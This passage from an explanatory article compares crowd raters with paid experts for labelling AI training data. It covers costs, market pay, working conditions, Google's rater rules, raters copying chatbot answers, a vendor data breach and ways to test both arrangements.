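| Errors left | 20.9% | 9.1% |
| Damage at $50 per error | $10.46 | $4.55 |
| Total cost | $21.64 | $18.75 |

The raters look cheaper than the expert, even per correct verdict ($14.14 against $15.62), but these figures don't include the harm from wrong verdicts, which nobody can tell apart from the correct ones. When that harm is included, the raters are cheaper only if each error does less than about $26 of damage. Above that, the expert is cheaper.

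A single rater with no reviewers costs $5 and leaves 30% of verdicts wrong. This is the cheapest option when an error costs less than about $44, and above that the expert is cheapest. On these assumptions, a rater with two reviewers is never the cheapest. If each reviewer corrected half of the wrong verdicts and spoiled only 2% of the right ones, this option would be cheapest for errors costing between about $31 and $370. The developer therefore needs to measure how often reviewers correct and spoil verdicts before paying for them.

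Raters are a better choice for simple tasks. If a rater is right 90% of the time, the reviewers in the first example would lower accuracy to 87.5%, so the developer should leave them out. One rater then costs $5 and is wrong 10% of the time, and the expert is worth the extra money only if an error costs more than about $1,000.

A higher expert rate also raises the break-even point. At $400 an hour, the expert arrangement costs $37.87 and is a better choice than the reviewed raters only when an error costs more than about $226. Reuse strengthens the case for experts because the damage from an error accumulates. A wrong rubric criterion that does 25 cents of damage each time a judge applies it does $250 of damage over 1,000 uses.

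The cost of training raters rises with the number of people. If 100 raters each spend four paid hours learning the guidelines, the developer pays $10,000, or $1 per answer over 10,000 answers. Training two experts for four hours each costs $1,200, or 12 cents per answer.

The pool's advantage is speed. The reviewed raters need about 4,470 hours for 10,000 answers, nearly five times as many as the experts, but 300 people working 15 hours a week can finish in a week. Five experts at the same weekly hours need almost 13 weeks.

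### What the market pays

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. A year earlier, the data company Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

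Most work pays far less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board, listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Both hourly rates in the worked example fall inside that range, so a developer can't tell from the label "expert" what kind of person is doing the work.

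These are the rates offered to workers, and the developer also pays the vendor's margin. If a vendor added 30% to both arrangements, the break-even damage in the example would rise from about $26 to $33.

Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If it pays that much seven days a week, the average contractor receives about $930 a week. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. At 15 hours a week, the average contractor would earn about $62 an hour, close to the generalist rate, so most of the pool are probably not lawyers earning $400 an hour.

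Vendors have an interest in making their pools sound large and distinguished. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which excerpts a report by The Verge and New York Magazine at length. The figure counts people with doctorates together with people who have only lower degrees, and it does not show how many of them would work on a given project or how good their judgment is.

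In the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argued that the company can afford to pay some of the best poets $150 an hour because a poet who teaches a model something once improves its answers for billions of users. Foody profits from such hiring, but his argument about reuse is sound. It supports paying for better poets more than hiring more of them, and it also means that a poet's mistakes can reach just as many users.

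### Credentialed people in poor conditions

"You Could Be Next" (The Verge and New York Magazine, March 2026) follows a worker it calls Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing. Mercor added her to a project where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts, an ideal answer to each prompt and a detailed checklist defining that answer, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*. Each task took hours and was then checked by other workers, according to a Chinese translation of the report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

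Katya had to install monitoring software. Managers referred only to "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was canceled. Mercor then offered her work grading chatbot conversations. Having just lost one project without warning, she accepted. The onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep.

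One worker's experience may not be typical, but others describe similar interruptions. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in Longreads that between February and April 2026 she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms". Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. This is difficult because projects may end early, as the company tells applicants in its listings. New projects also start on short notice, so Mercor keeps a standing list of people in each field, according to its *Arts & Design Expert* listing.

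These conditions can spoil a real expert's work. A physician who doesn't know whether a chatbot serves patients or clinicians can't tell whether an answer should explain what a base deficit is. If the project ends after two days, the physician never learns which judgments were wrong, and whoever takes over has to settle the same borderline cases again.

The form of pay also affects how carefully experts work. If a vendor pays $12.50 per answer, a physician who takes five minutes per answer earns $150 an hour, while one who takes three earns $250. A physician who spends two extra minutes checking an unfamiliar potassium dose therefore earns less. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but monitoring software may then make someone who stops to think or reads a printed guideline look idle.

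A developer should change the working conditions and test again before concluding that a credentialed pool gives poor verdicts. The contract can require the vendor to keep the same people for the whole project, tell them what the model is for, pay them for reading time and show them their results. If a physician who did badly before does well under those terms, the developer doesn't need to replace them.

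### Google's raters and the no-skip rule

Fortune (2023) reported that contract raters for Google had told Bloomberg they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

Raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, could once skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on TechCrunch's account of the internal guidance, reports that this changed in December 2024. The new rule read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. They could still skip prompts with a large part missing, or with harmful content that required a consent form. One contractor objected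 that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better suited to it.

Raters later described the same problem to the Guardian. Tangermann writes in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that GlobalLogic paid them $16 to $21 an hour, and that raters with no special expertise had to check answers on astrophysics, architecture and medicine. One rater was under pressure to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured a patient reading it.

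In response, Google told Engadget that raters judge style and format as well as content, and only need to rate the parts they understand. It also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

The point about style is fair, since raters can notice a broken table without knowing the subject. The point about measurement is weaker, because a developer comparing two versions of a model still needs informative ratings. Suppose informed raters would prefer the new version 60% of the time, but half of the raters don't understand the subject and choose at random. The measured preference falls to 55%, and the developer needs about four times as many ratings to detect it. If the uninformed raters favour confident or longer answers instead of choosing at random, more ratings won't help.

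A skip also shows which items need an expert. A "not my field" note can show this too, but only if it is kept with the rating and someone acts on it. When a developer averages the scores and discards the notes, a guess about chemotherapy counts as much as an informed rating.

Labour disputes have disrupted this pool as well. In February 2025, a union made a complaint over raters' right to discuss pay and conditions. A team leader among GlobalLogic's "super-raters", who work on Google's AI products, said the firm introduced a new policy on workers' online social spaces after he circulated a survey about pay, according to Fortune (2025). Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports, citing Wired, that more than 200 of the contractors later lost their jobs within about two months, after demanding better pay and conditions and trying to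 unionise. The project lost people who had learned its guidelines, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### When raters ask a model

A rater who doesn't know a subject and has a deadline can paste the question into a chatbot. In a 2023 experiment, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The task was small and chatbots were new, so the figure is a poor guide to how often raters use them now.

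When raters copy answers from a model, the developer gets fewer independent opinions. Suppose 40% of raters copy from the same popular model. With three raters per item, at least two will have copied on about 35% of items, so the model's answer will be the majority answer. The developer will have paid three people for an answer the model could have provided for less than a cent. If that model is also the one being trained, or resembles it, the raters who copy will approve the errors they were supposed to catch.

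A generalist with a strong 2026 model will answer many specialist questions better than one without it, so banning raters from using models may lower the quality of individual verdicts. To distinguish the rater's contribution from the model's, the developer can ask raters to enter their own verdict first, then consult a model and record whether they changed their minds.

A ban on copying from AI models is difficult to enforce when raters answer with a single click, because there is no text for a classifier to examine, and monitoring software on a laptop doesn't record what a rater does on a phone. One check is to include items on which popular models are known to give the same wrong answer. A rater who repeatedly makes those mistakes, while doing well on similar items, is probably copying. Experts can copy too, so they should get the same items.

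### What a large pool does better

To learn which tone ordinary users prefer, a developer needs a large sample of those users rather than five physicians. A survey of 400 randomly chosen users can estimate a preference to within about five percentage points, but five people are too few for a useful estimate.

A large pool also covers subjects and languages that a small group can't. The Verge and New York Magazine found listings for chefs, archivists, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Many of the conversations Katya graded appeared to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Someone who has taught English there might notice an unhelpful correction that an American copywriter would approve.

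Variety helps in the search for failures for a different reason. Suppose a dangerous answer appears only after an unusual series of questions. If 100 varied testers each have a 2% chance of finding it, and their attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. With five independent experts who each have a 10% chance, it is only 41%. An expert may still have to decide whether what the testers found is dangerous.

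The classic evidence for cheap labels is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which used Mechanical Turk workers for five language tasks: recognising emotion, rating word similarity, deciding whether one sentence implies another, ordering events in time and choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word. On all five, the workers' labels agreed closely with existing expert labels. For emotions in news headlines, an average of about four non-expert labels matched the quality of one expert's label.

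That result holds for tasks that most fluent readers can do, where a single cheap label is unreliable mainly because of noise. Averaging can't correct a misconception that the raters share, as with the bicarbonate dose. A developer can tell which case applies by collecting ten cheap labels for each of a few hundred items that already have trusted labels. More raters can help if accuracy keeps rising as labels are added, but the developer should stop buying more labels if accuracy levels off well below the expert's.

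### What a small group can get wrong

One expert's habits can become the standard without anyone choosing them. Suppose a physician adds "advises seeing a doctor" to every rubric, including those for questions about mild hay fever. If that physician writes all 200 rubrics, training will reward the advice on every question. If 100 physicians write two rubrics each and ten of them share the habit, the habit will affect only a tenth of the rubrics.

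High consistency can hide such a habit. The retina specialists in Krause's study learned that they were using different definitions only when they discussed cases, and a specialist working alone would have looked consistent.

Hiring more people from the same hospital may not help, since they may have learned the same habits. A developer should have a specialist from another institution judge a sample of cases, including some that seem settled. Where the two experts disagree, the developer should check whether the first expert's choice reflects the profession's standard, the developer's purpose or personal taste.

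Departures are the other weakness. If five experts each have an independent 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is 67%. The group can usually keep working after losing one, unless that person was the only cardiologist or the only one who remembered why the rules are the way they are.

An expert is easier to replace if their past decisions and reasons are written down. A new physician can judge 100 stored cases without seeing the old verdicts, which takes about eight hours and costs $1,250 at $150 an hour. Where the new verdicts differ from the old ones, the old standard either depended on unwritten knowledge or was wrong. The developer should make this comparison while the departing expert is still available to explain the differences.

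### Security and the loss of a vendor

A large pool depends less on any one rater and more on the company that runs it. In April 2026, one such company, Mercor, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. The breach may also have exposed how AI companies train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and both OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. A class action covered more than 40,000 people.

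A vendor that serves several competing developers is an attractive target because one break-in can reveal every client's methods. Rubrics are particularly sensitive, since they describe what a developer wants its next model to do. Using a small group reduces the number of people and accounts with access, but the group can still be breached. According to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), the same attack affected thousands of firms. Five physicians using the library on a developer's project could have been among the victims.

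Demand for Mercor's services continued after the breach. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation nine months earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among its customers. Investors' enthusiasm is evidence that developers want the service, but not that its verdicts are accurate or its systems secure.

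Vendors can also go out of business. Sama, a data company that had worked for OpenAI and Meta, began liquidating in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Individual raters may be easy to replace, but the record of how they reached their verdicts is hard to rebuild, so a developer that relies on a vendor should keep its own copies of the guidelines, verdicts, reasons and reference cases. Another group can then continue the work.

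### Comparing both arrangements on the same budget

Label accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which arrangement produces the better model. The fairest way to compare them is to give both the same budget, train the same starting model on each set of labels, and test the two trained models on cases that neither group has seen.

On the assumptions in the cost example, leaving training costs aside, $20,000 buys:

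| Arrangement | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and two reviewers | about 1,790 | about 1,410 | about 370 |
| Expert and sampled second opinion | about 1,410 | about 1,280 | about 130 |
| Single rater | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 |

The reviewed raters supply more correct labels than the experts, but also nearly three times as many wrong ones. Which set trains the better model depends on whether the errors are scattered or mostly push the model in the same direction, as labels approving the full bicarbonate dose would.

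In 2008, Snow and colleagues found that non-expert labels could be as effective as expert labels for training systems to recognise emotion. Their systems were far simpler than current language models, and the task required no professional knowledge. Vendors' figures for credentials and headcount don't show whether a few experts or a large contractor pool works better.

A developer can run the trial on one kind of task before committing a large budget. Both groups should get the same guidelines and deadline, and the cost of each should include managers' pay and any vendor's fee. Each training run should be repeated several times, since chance can make one model look better. Physicians from neither group should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record dangerous errors separately from style problems. If the pool's model writes more clearly but makes more dosing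 errors, the developer can pay the pool to judge clarity and the experts to check doses.
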